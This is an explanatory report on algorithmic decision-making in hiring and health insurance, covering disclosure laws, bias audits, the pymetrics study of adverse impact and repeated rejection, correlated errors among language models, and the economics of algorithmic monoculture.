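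The required figures do not show whether software helped make a decision. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 per cent of the large health insurers in a 2024 survey by state regulators used AI for prior authorization. Fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI, and only half have a process for deciding when to tell patients.

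Keeping doctors uninformed matters because a busy surgical practice sees hundreds of refusals from several insurers, while a patient sees only one. The practice could notice that one insurer had started refusing a certain operation soon after installing new software. But even a candid insurer might struggle to say whether software made a particular decision. Many plans must have a medical professional review every refusal, but a program may have selected and summarised the evidence that the reviewer read. Mello and colleagues worry that such summaries suggest an answer before the reviewer has formed one.

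### New York's experiment with hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The law firm DLA Piper explains in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that employers using a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates that the tool will be used and what it assesses. The notice must also include instructions for requesting a different selection process, but employers need not offer one unless another law requires it, such as for a candidate with a disability.

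The audit's main figure is the impact ratio. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under federal guidance, a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 points to adverse impact, meaning that the tool selects one group at a markedly lower rate than another. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The law relies on applicants to read the audit and go elsewhere.

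*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether job applicants could find employers' audits and notices. In the study, 155 students searched for these documents from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. An average search took them through 17 or more pages, and fewer than a third of the documents they identified as audits actually were audits. None of the audits contained enough information to help someone decide whether to apply. The students never submitted applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only after someone applies.

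Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so the missing documents don't prove that they broke it. The law applies only if the employer relies on the program's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can rent the same program, and an applicant can get a notice from one and nothing from the other. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. An applicant who finds no notice cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, uses one and thinks it exempt, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

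The published audits looked suspiciously good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have an incentive to withhold a bad ratio because publishing it could give evidence to someone suing for discrimination. Withholding it risks a fine of up to 1,500 dollars a day, or about 547,500 a year. So an applicant who compared employers by their published ratios would mostly learn which ones had good results to publish.

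The law has been most effective at revealing whose algorithm was used, since the audits usually named the vendor. The 18 audits contained only 13 distinct reports, because some employers had posted the same report as their vendor. An applicant who noticed that two firms had posted the same report would know that the same program would assess them at both.

A later and much longer search found more audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year and collected 116, many of which covered several tools. They still found them for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. The city keeps no public register, and some employers had overwritten an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Many audits also left out applicants whose race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated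 that, depending on who those applicants were, tools that seemed to clear the 0.8 mark could often fall below it.

The city enforces the law mainly by answering complaints, which is a poor fit for a law meant to help people who don't know what happened to them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the right department. That department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, where the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones. The department agreed to most of the recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) separately requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

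### Notice and explanation elsewhere

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, including hiring, promotion and discipline. The law also forbids them to use AI in a discriminatory way in these decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

Colorado's duties are not yet in force. The start of the state's 2024 AI law slipped from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and the legislature then replaced it with a new law, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. The new law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Deployers will then have to notify people before a program plays a material part in an important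 decision about them, and explain any unfavorable outcome within 30 days. The maximum penalty is 20,000 dollars per violation, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026).

The European Union has had a duty to explain for longer. Since 2018 its General Data Protection Regulation has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision with serious effects on them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to the case of an Austrian whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract of 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that handing over a formula was not enough, but that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. Of these duties, this one comes closest to helping people judge whether a decision was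 wrong. A job applicant who learned that she was rejected because of one answer about weekend shifts would know what to dispute. But the right covers only decisions that a machine in effect makes alone, so it doesn't apply if a recruiter properly weighs the score before deciding.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets further duties for hiring software, including a duty to tell applicants when an employer is using it on them. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

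### Letting others do the noticing

Ordinary people may not need to read insurers' figures themselves. Schwartz and Wilde pointed to magazines that rate cars and stereos, which exist because some buyers will pay for the information. KFF likewise suggests that intermediaries could gather and explain insurers' figures, and its own comparison is a start. A journalist or comparison site has to find the figures only once, and patients can then read the result in a minute.

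The reply works well for comparisons between deployers and fairly well for naming vendors. Massachusetts shows how useful detailed figures can be. In 2025 the state made insurers hand over prior authorization data, with counts, for each type of service, and it published an analysis in 2026. It then barred insurers from requiring approval for a range of treatments, including physical therapy and scans for cancer patients. Insurers had nearly always approved some of these treatments anyway. The regulator both noticed the problem and corrected it, and no patient had to change insurer.

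An intermediary cannot tell an applicant whether her own rejection was a mistake, and it can compare deployers only if it has data on them. A car magazine can get its data by buying a car and driving it. Researchers can send employers fictitious applications, and the largest American study of this kind sent 83,000 to 108 big companies. But the replies don't show whether a person or a program made the decision.

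Some patterns of disadvantage can be found only by examining the records of many decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million applications that a vendor, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers. The vendor's own researchers had earlier pooled all the jobs and found no group disadvantaged enough to prompt scrutiny. The new study examined each job separately and found disadvantages large enough to do so. No applicant could have discovered this, and neither could an employer that saw only its own candidates. The study was possible because pymetrics agreed to share the data and gave up any right to veto the findings. That access ran until 31 December 2025.

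## Shared vendors and repeated rejection in hiring

Suppose the warehouse applicant gives up on the first employer and applies for a similar job at a supermarket's depot. She has a new chance only if the depot might judge her differently, which is the second of the five conditions for exit. The pymetrics records are the best evidence so far on how often that condition holds in hiring, because they follow the same people across applications.

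### Four ways for employers to be alike

The warehouse and the depot might buy from the same vendor, run the same model, run separate models that behave alike, or reach the same decision about her. Each of these can happen without the others, though people often treat them as one thing. Only the decision affects her directly.

A vendor may build a separate model for each client. If it trains one on a warehouse's staff and another on a depot's, an applicant may do badly at the warehouse and well at the depot. A shared model that always gives the same answers the same score leaves her worse off, because her score will be identical at both. Each employer can still set its own cut-off, so a score of 0.4 might fail at the warehouse and pass at the depot.

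Separate models can agree because their developers built them in similar ways. Algorithmic monoculture originally meant that many decision-makers relied on one algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) widened the term to cover similar algorithms. They proposed that systems with shared components, such as training data, will fail the same people more often. In their tests on three standard datasets, sharing training data reliably had this effect. Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. Failures fell on the same people more often when the researchers added only a simple final layer to the shared model than when they retrained all of it.

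Human recruiters also reject the same people when their firms have the same needs or they share the same prejudices. But prejudice varies between firms. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21 per cent of firms accounted for 46 per cent of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant who left one of those firms could expect fairer treatment at most others.

### What customer counts leave out

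A few vendors have very large shares of the market. In 2021 HireVue, which sells video interviews and automated assessments, had 700 corporate customers, including more than 30 of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies. By May 2023, more than 60 of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used HireVue's algorithms, according to the pymetrics study by Bommasani and colleagues. Workday is another large vendor, and a rejected applicant has sued it over its screening tools in Mobley v. Workday. Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, warns in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that one dominant vendor's quirks can spread across a whole sector.

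A vendor's customer count does not measure how many employers share a model. The vendor pymetrics ran 555 models for the 156 employers in its records, and only 42 of those models served more than one company. Of the 12,090 possible pairs of employers, 142 (about 1.2 per cent) had a model in common. The true number may be somewhat higher, because pymetrics may have filed the same model under different labels for different clients.

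A vendor's customer count also doesn't show which jobs an employer uses the software for, how much weight its recruiters give the score, or whether the same people apply to different clients. A bank in London and a factory in Ohio could use the same model without anyone applying to both. A long list of vendors doesn't guarantee variety either, because rival products may be trained on the same data. Bommasani and colleagues therefore doubt that ordinary measures of market concentration would show how often the same people are rejected.

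### How pymetrics scored people

Pymetrics used online games instead of CVs. Applicants played 12 or 16 short games, including one that involved popping balloons, which measured traits such as processing speed, trust in others and willingness to take risks.

To build a model for a job, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role as examples of people to recommend, and random profiles from its database as examples of people not to recommend. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to use as examples. This method finds people who play the games like current staff, but it does not check whether people who play differently would do the job badly.

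The models recommended 58.2 per cent of applications on average, and Bommasani and colleagues count the other 41.8 per cent as rejections. A position drew 2,404 applications on average, so recruiters were unlikely to look at anyone the model had not recommended. Counting these applications as rejections is reasonable for most of these jobs, but a recommendation is not a hiring decision. Some clients asked for three or five grades instead of two, and other research has found that when fewer people apply, recruiters shortlist between 18 and 31 per cent of those in the bottom half of an algorithm's ranking.

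Pymetrics kept each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who applied to a second client within that time did not replay the 12 standard games. The second client might have a different model, but it would score her on the same results.

The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion.

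### Adverse impact, job by job

Across all jobs combined, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black people and 58.3 per cent of those from White people. The ratio of 0.90 is above the 0.8 threshold for adverse impact, but American guidance applies that threshold to each job separately, which gives quite a different result.

An invented example shows how combining results across jobs can hide a gap. A vendor's model for a warehouse job recommends 60 of 100 Black applicants and 45 of 100 White applicants, while its model for a finance job recommends 30 of 100 Black applicants and 45 of 100 White applicants. Across both jobs, the vendor recommends 90 of 200 applicants from each group, so the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 1. In finance alone, that ratio is 0.67, a statistically significant gap.

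| Group | Recommended, all jobs pooled | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |

The last column is much higher than the one before it for Black and Asian applicants because many of their applications went to positions with adverse impact. If the models had recommended these groups at the same rate as the most favored group in each of those positions, about 40,000 more applications would have reached a recruiter. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the study's authors for the university's AI institute, reports that 26 per cent of Black applicants were affected, but that figure is the share of their applications.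 The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one position with adverse impact was 30.7 per cent.

These figures probably understate the problem, because about 60 per cent of applicants did not state their race and the analysis left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants did. Bommasani and colleagues also used a strict statistical correction for testing many positions at once. Without it, 17.6 per cent of positions would show adverse impact on Black applicants. However, more than four in ten of the employers were based outside North America, where the American rule may not apply. Even under American law, adverse impact is grounds for an investigation and does not by itself prove that an employer broke the law.

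The study does not establish why the gaps arose. Sarah Bana, another co-author, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that she suspected two causes. Behavior in the games may act as a stand-in for race, since people who have been poor may treat risk differently. The models also learned from each firm's existing staff, who may not have been very diverse. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

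About nine in ten of the positions tested showed no adverse impact on Black applicants, so many of the applicants who faced it could have had better odds elsewhere, even with other clients of the same vendor. But they had no way to tell which positions to avoid. New York's bias audits may not help them, because the city's guidance to auditors appears to call for pooling data across positions and employers.

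### Turned down everywhere

Systemic rejection occurs when every deployer a person applies to turns her down. It differs from adverse impact, which concerns groups, and a group can do well at one employer and badly at another. In the pymetrics records, 10 per cent of the people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, as were 4 per cent of those who applied to ten.

Some people would have had this experience through bad luck alone. To judge how many, Bommasani and colleagues use an independence baseline, the rate of systemic rejection that would arise if each decision were statistically independent of the others. At the average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent, four independent decisions would all go against someone with probability

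0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 per cent of the time. Ten would do so about once in 6,000 cases.

This calculation exaggerates the excess because some jobs are harder to get than others. Suppose half of the applicants try only jobs that reject 60 per cent of people, and the other half try only jobs that reject 23.6 per cent. The average rejection rate is still 41.8 per cent. But if each person's four applications were decided independently, 13 per cent of people in the harder market and 0.3 per cent in the easier one would be rejected all four times. That averages 6.6 per cent across all applicants, more than twice the first estimate.

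Bommasani and colleagues therefore used each position's own rate. If an applicant tried k positions that recommended shares s₁, s₂, …, sₖ of their applicants, her baseline chance of getting no recommendation is

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₖ),

and the baseline for everyone who sent k applications is the average of these chances. The observed rate of systemic rejection was higher than this baseline at every number of applications, by far more than chance could explain.

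Shared models explain little of the excess in repeated rejections, because very few people applied to two companies that used the same model. Most of the excess arose when different models from one vendor rejected the same person based on the same stored game results.

Few applicants sent as many as ten applications. About 84 per cent appear only once in the records, 35,712 people sent four applications, and 522 sent ten, so the 4 per cent who were rejected all ten times are about 21 people. The study also counts positions rather than employers, and may include people who applied several times to the same firm. Because people who find a job usually stop applying, those who continue may have had more rejections than average. This could produce some of the excess of repeated rejections even if the models judged them independently.

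#### The comparison with fictitious applicants

Bommasani and colleagues checked the baseline against the study that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 big American companies. Those employers contacted only about a quarter of applicants, so repeated failure was common, but about as common as it would be if employers decided independently. Among fictitious applicants who sent four applications, the baseline predicted that 33.3 per cent would hear from nobody, and 28.9 per cent did. Among those who sent fifteen, it predicted 1.6 per cent, and the result was 1.9 per cent. The differences were no bigger than chance would produce. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess they found may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single vendor.

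The comparison supports that conclusion only weakly. The earlier study used invented CVs that were equally appealing to employers, apart from details that hinted at characteristics such as race, sex or age. Each CV generally went to only one firm, so Bommasani and colleagues counted CVs as one person's if they shared a name and nine other features. Real applicants differ in skill, and recruiters who can recognize skill will tend to turn down the same weak candidates, with or without software. Employers have much less reason to agree about equally qualified imaginary people. The result does show that these firms' prejudices and whims did not tend to disadvantage the same people, but it cannot show how often human recruiters would agree about the real applicants who played the pymetrics games.

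#### What applying more widely would have done

Pymetrics's models always gave the same output for the same input, so the researchers could find out what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through its models, and got usable results for 939 people and 495 models. Each of the 939 got recommendations from at least 52 models, or 11 per cent. This is less bleak than the summary for Stanford HAI, which said that hiring tools "shut the same people out of jobs everywhere they apply".

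But nobody applies for 495 jobs, and many of these would have been in the wrong country or line of work. For a more realistic test, the researchers limited each person's pool to the models that had assessed her and any other model that shared an applicant with one of those. The pools averaged 145 models, compared with the 1.23 that had assessed the typical person. The researchers then drew models at random from each person's pool and recorded how often none of them recommended her.

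The chance of getting no recommendation fell below 0.1 per cent at 25 applications to clients of the same vendor, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. Applying elsewhere did help, but a recommendation gets an applicant only as far as a human recruiter. The simulation gave a random sample of people the same number of tries, so differences in who keeps applying did not affect the result.

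### Misjudged applicants or weaker ones

The excess shows that the models tended to make the same decision about a person. This could be because they made the same mistake about her, or because she really was a weaker candidate for most of these jobs.

A simple calculation shows why the rejections alone cannot settle this. Suppose a fifth of applicants are rejected 82 per cent of the time and the rest 32 per cent of the time, with each decision otherwise independent. The overall rejection rate is then 42 per cent, almost exactly the rate at pymetrics. The systemic rejection rate is 10 per cent for people who make four applications, which matches the records, and about 3 per cent for those who make ten, which is close to them. I chose these numbers to fit, and many others would fit too.

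The people in that fifth might do most of these jobs badly, in which case repeated rejection is the right result and not a failure of exit. They might have a lasting trait, such as slow reactions, that lowers their scores without affecting their work. Or they might have played the games on a bad day. Because pymetrics reused the results for 330 days, one bad day would look like a lasting trait at every client the person tried during that time. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart because they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance.

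Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) proved a general version of this difficulty in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. However strongly a set of yes-or-no outcomes agree, some hidden characteristics could account for all of the agreement, so that the outcomes are independent once the analyst allows for those characteristics. A record of decisions therefore cannot prove by itself that the decision-makers share a flaw. Analysts first have to decide how much agreement they would expect from sound decisions, and they can reasonably disagree about that.

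Bana advised employers to let a random subset of applicants past the first stage and see how they perform, as some lenders do to learn about borrowers they would otherwise refuse. Comparing people who replayed the games after 330 days with people whose old results pymetrics reused would show how much of the excess came from a single sitting. Neither method would show whether the pattern extends to other vendors, since software that reads CVs may behave quite differently from software that scores games.

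### When a language model reads the CV

The pymetrics records end in December 2022, before employers began using language models widely to sort applicants. These models come from many companies, so they might give applicants more variety than a single vendor does. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different models make different mistakes.

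They first used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions, and looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. In one collection, with 71 models, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time. In the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for random guessing.

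Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An employer that switched from one to the other would have hardly changed its errors.

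The researchers then had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and compared some of these ratings with their own. The models tended to differ from the researchers in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. This is weaker evidence of shared error than the multiple-choice results, because CV ratings have no answer key and the models may sometimes be right when they disagree with the researchers.

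Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which every firm has the same job to fill and interviews the top quarter of candidates. If 20 firms ranked people independently, 0.3 per cent of candidates (0.75 to the twentieth power) would get no interview. If all 20 used one model, 75 per cent would get none, because every firm would pick the same people. When each firm used a different model, about 20 per cent got none, so most candidates rejected by one firm got an interview at another. Some of those left out may have been poor candidates for the job, but the simulation does not separate them from the rest.

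A further simulation measured how much applying to more firms helps. There were 60 applicants for 30 jobs, and each person applied to a random number of firms. When firms ranked people at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one. When all firms used the same model, that person was only about twice as likely. These ratios directly measure how much an applicant gains from being able to go elsewhere. They don't measure whether shared models leave more people jobless overall, because the number of jobs stays the same.

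#### How much of the agreement is suspicious

Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the same kind of multiple-choice data and allowed for the fact that some questions are harder than others. Two models that both fail on hard questions will agree often without having anything special in common. They used a formula from educational testing, in which the probability that model j answers item i correctly is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

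Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. With item difficulty accounted for, most of the excess agreement shrank considerably, and some turned slightly negative.

Jo and colleagues did not conclude that language models are independent after all. The formula estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own failures, so a mistake that all the models share makes the question look hard. When the researchers analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed hardly correlated. As they added models from other companies, OpenAI's began to stand out as similar to one another. Shared errors are thus hardest to detect when nearly every model in the sample has them.

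Applicants raise the same ambiguity as hard questions. If every model rejects both a weak candidate and a strong one with an unusual CV, the two could have identical records. Only evidence from outside the models, such as how people perform once hired, can distinguish them.

#### What further training does to the same models

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for a point in development at which models become more alike. They studied ten language models from ten providers, each in two versions: a base model, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained model, trained further to follow instructions and give useful answers. All ten were small enough to run on a single chip and are weaker than the leading commercial systems.

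In each test, the researchers gave a model a vacancy and two candidate profiles and asked it which candidate to interview. They changed only the name and graduation year on one profile, to signal the candidate's race (Black or White), gender (male or female) and age (younger or older). They covered 76 occupations and asked every model each version of a question 20 times, because a language model may answer differently on each run. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time.

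Post-training raised the excluded share from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. The share would have been about 1 per cent if each model had independently disfavoured a random half of the candidates. These figures do not estimate how many job-seekers would be rejected everywhere, because one of the two candidates had to lose each comparison. Ten models that agreed perfectly would exclude about half of the candidates by this definition, including those who lost to a clearly better rival.

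Most of the added agreement seems to be about merit. Skills, job titles and degrees explained 9.3 per cent of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5 per cent in the post-trained models', while race, sex and age explained about 1.5 per cent in both. Models' agreement about individual profiles rose much more than their agreement about how to treat each demographic group.

Post-training had no consistent effect on race or sex bias across models, but it shifted eight of the ten models towards younger candidates. The base models were already about 2 percentage points less likely to choose a candidate over 45 than one under 35, and post-training widened that gap to nearly 6 points. After post-training, 20.1 per cent of older candidates and 14.5 per cent of younger ones met the definition of exclusion. An older applicant who leaves one employer for another that uses a different model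 would therefore often meet the same bias again, which is much less true of bias by race or sex.

The share of candidates excluded depends heavily on how an employer uses the model. When Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate a single candidate from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between two, fewer than 1 per cent of candidates met the definition of exclusion with the base models, compared with 47 to 55 per cent with the post-trained models, depending on the demographic group.

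## Whether algorithmic monoculture leaves fewer real alternatives

When employers use similar models, an applicant rejected by one is often rejected by the others. Researchers disagree about how much this harms her compared with a market in which each employer judges applicants independently, partly because they measure different things. Some count the people who end up without a job, while others ask whether someone rejected by one employer gets a fresh judgement from the next. Few ask whether an employer loses anything when a rejected applicant goes elsewhere.

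### The argument from exclusion

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman made the best-known case against monoculture in 2022. Every way of screening people produces some mistakes. They argue that an employer that rejects someone for a foolish reason does her no great wrong, because employers owe nobody a job and the next one may judge her differently. But if many employers use the same algorithm, its mistakes fall on the same people each time. Human mistakes typically vary, as Creel notes in the abstract for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025). With a shared algorithm, a quirk that would have kept someone out of one job can shut her out of a whole line of work. Creel and Hellman hold that so large a harm needs a justification, even if the algorithm is accurate overall, and even if the people it shuts out share no race, sex or similar trait.

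Repeated rejection is not always unjust. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam.

Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, asked what ought to vary between employers. They borrowed the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision that people have to get past to reach other opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is a strict requirement instead of a mild preference. For example, a CV screener is a severe bottleneck if a whole industry uses it as a cut-off, but not if one firm uses it as a rough guide. Jain and colleagues think a severe bottleneck can justify intervention even if the test itself is fair.

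They also conclude that variety among vendors, models or criteria matters only if it gives more kinds of people access to opportunities. They imagine a rich society in which one algorithm gives 99 per cent of people a good life and excludes a different 1 per cent each year, so nobody is shut out for long. A dozen vendors whose programs all favor the same small group would give applicants less opportunity.

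### How competition can spread a shared algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that firms can have an incentive to judge people the same way their rivals do. This weakens the market argument that monoculture would correct itself because a firm that judged people differently could hire the good candidates its rivals missed.

Suppose two firms each have one job to fill, and the same three people apply to both. Ana would be worth 20,000 dollars a year to either firm, Ben 10,000 and Cal nothing, but the firms do not know this and must estimate the ranking. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest person on its list who is still available. A firm can rely on its own recruiter, who ranks independently of the other firm's, or buy an algorithm that gives every buyer the same ranking. A recruiter puts Ana first 57 per cent of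 the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time.

The numbers are invented, but the errors follow a standard model that Kleinberg and Raghavan used. In that model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor, here 2 for the recruiters and about 2.2 for the algorithm. The table shows the average yearly value of a firm's hire, in dollars.

| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
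|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 12,415 | 12,280 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 12,789 | 12,372 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each then gets 12,372 dollars instead of the 12,415 it would get if neither did. Ana is also worse off, because she ends up without a job 12.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent if both firms use their recruiters.

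If the firm that hires second uses the same list as the first, it takes the runner-up, even when the list was wrong to put Ana last. With its own list, it would have assessed Ana again. The algorithm's extra accuracy is too small to make up for losing that second assessment.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms can each gain by using the same hiring algorithm, yet together hire worse people than if they had ranked applicants independently. This can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the person at the top of either list must be better, on average, than the person just below. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, since that leaves better people to choose from.

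The proof starts with an algorithm just good enough that, if one firm has bought it, the other does equally well by buying it or keeping its recruiter. So if both buy it, each does only as well as a firm with a recruiter does against a rival with the algorithm. A firm with a recruiter does better when its rival also has a recruiter, so both firms would gain if neither bought the algorithm. Making the algorithm very slightly better gives each firm a definite reason to buy it, but most of the loss from both buying remains.

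The range of accuracy in which this happens can be narrow. In the example, the algorithm has to put Ana first between about 59.3 and 60.5 per cent of the time. A more accurate algorithm would improve both firms' hires. With a less accurate one, a firm whose rival had bought it would do better to keep its recruiter. The losses are also often small. Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out one case in which hires were about 4 per cent less valuable in total, and another, with three firms, in which the difference was about 0.2 per cent. Under one common model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

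Still, within that range competition pushes firms into monoculture and keeps them there. A firm that went back to its recruiter while the others kept the algorithm would lose 92 dollars a year. This resembles what Hirschman called competition as collusive behavior, in which rivals with the same fault trade disappointed customers. No firm's revenue falls, and customers who are busy trying other brands do not complain. Employers that share an algorithm likewise pass one another the people it ranks low, who apply elsewhere instead of objecting. These employers face even less pressure than Hirschman's firms because applicants bring no revenue, so under the inequality for the deployer's loss they have no reason to correct the fault.

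Monoculture can do only limited harm to employers. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), the latter a co-author of the 2021 result, give the fullest defence of monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They point out that if every rival relies on one algorithm with a narrow set of information, a firm that gathers different information can find good people the others overlooked. They also cite a proof that when firms are free to choose between shared and independent rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best possible, and usually much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in markets that fit its model. But these results measure welfare by the quality of the people hired, which can be high even when many equally good people find no job.

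### The number of people left without a job

Peng and Garg (2023) showed in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that a shared algorithm need not leave more people jobless, although the argument from exclusion seems to imply that it does. In their model, every firm wants the best applicants but sees only an estimate of each person's quality, equal to the true value plus a random error. All firms share one estimate under monoculture, while under polyculture each firm makes its own with a different and largely independent method. Firms make offers to everyone above a pass mark, which settles at the level that exactly fills their jobs, and applicants accept the offer they like best.

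Suppose 1,000 people each apply to every firm, and the firms have 500 jobs between them. Half the applicants are strong, with a true value of 2, and half are weak, with a value of 0. The error is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10.

| How firms judge | Pass mark | Strong applicants hired | Weak applicants hired | People without a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared estimate, any number of firms | 6.0 | 60% | 40% | 500 |
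| 2 firms, separate estimates | 8.0 | 64% | 36% | 500 |
| 10 firms, separate estimates | 9.9 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 500 |
| 25 firms, separate estimates | almost 10 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 500 |

The last column never changes because the number of jobs is fixed. Fewer people would clear a given pass mark if they had only one estimate, so the mark falls until the jobs are full. Monoculture therefore leaves the same number of people without jobs, but more of them are strong applicants. With one shared estimate, 200 of the 500 strong applicants get no job, compared with about 47 when ten firms judge separately. A strong applicant needs a high score from only one firm, and with ten tries she will probably get one. Weak applicants get ten tries too, but they can hardly ever reach 9.9.

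The people who do get hired may prefer monoculture. Someone who clears the mark at one firm clears it at all of them, so everyone hired gets their first choice of employer, while those rejected have no alternatives. With ten firms judging separately, only about 22 per cent of those hired in this example would get theirs. Hedden and Raghavan add that having several offers may help a candidate bargain for better pay.

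Polyculture's advantage in picking good people depends on evaluators' errors being independent and large overestimates being rare. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that the errors are ever fully independent. Human recruiters share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating those with foreign accents, and programs often learn from overlapping data. If large overestimates are common, the highest of ten scores mostly reflects luck, and in the extreme case, Hedden and Raghavan note, polyculture does no better than picking people at random.

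#### Three candidates and two firms

Hedden and Raghavan make the same point about numbers with an example of three candidates, Ana, Ben and Cal. Two firms hire one person each, and nothing is known about their algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings, and Cal goes without a job in the two that put him last. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. Cal goes without a job in the 12 where the first firm hires someone else and the second ranks him below the other remaining candidate. His chance of missing out is one in three either way.

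Contrary to the critics' intuition, an applicant judged by separate algorithms can miss out even if none of them ranks him near the bottom, since every firm could rank him second and hire someone else. The same reasoning applies to groups. If every available algorithm were so biased that it put all the members of some group last, a shared one would certainly shut a group out, while separate ones might not. If no algorithm were that biased, a shared one could not shut out a whole group, but separate ones still could, through an unlucky combination of rankings. Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to think either assumption more realistic. They suggest that discrimination may be easier to find and fix when it comes from one ranking.

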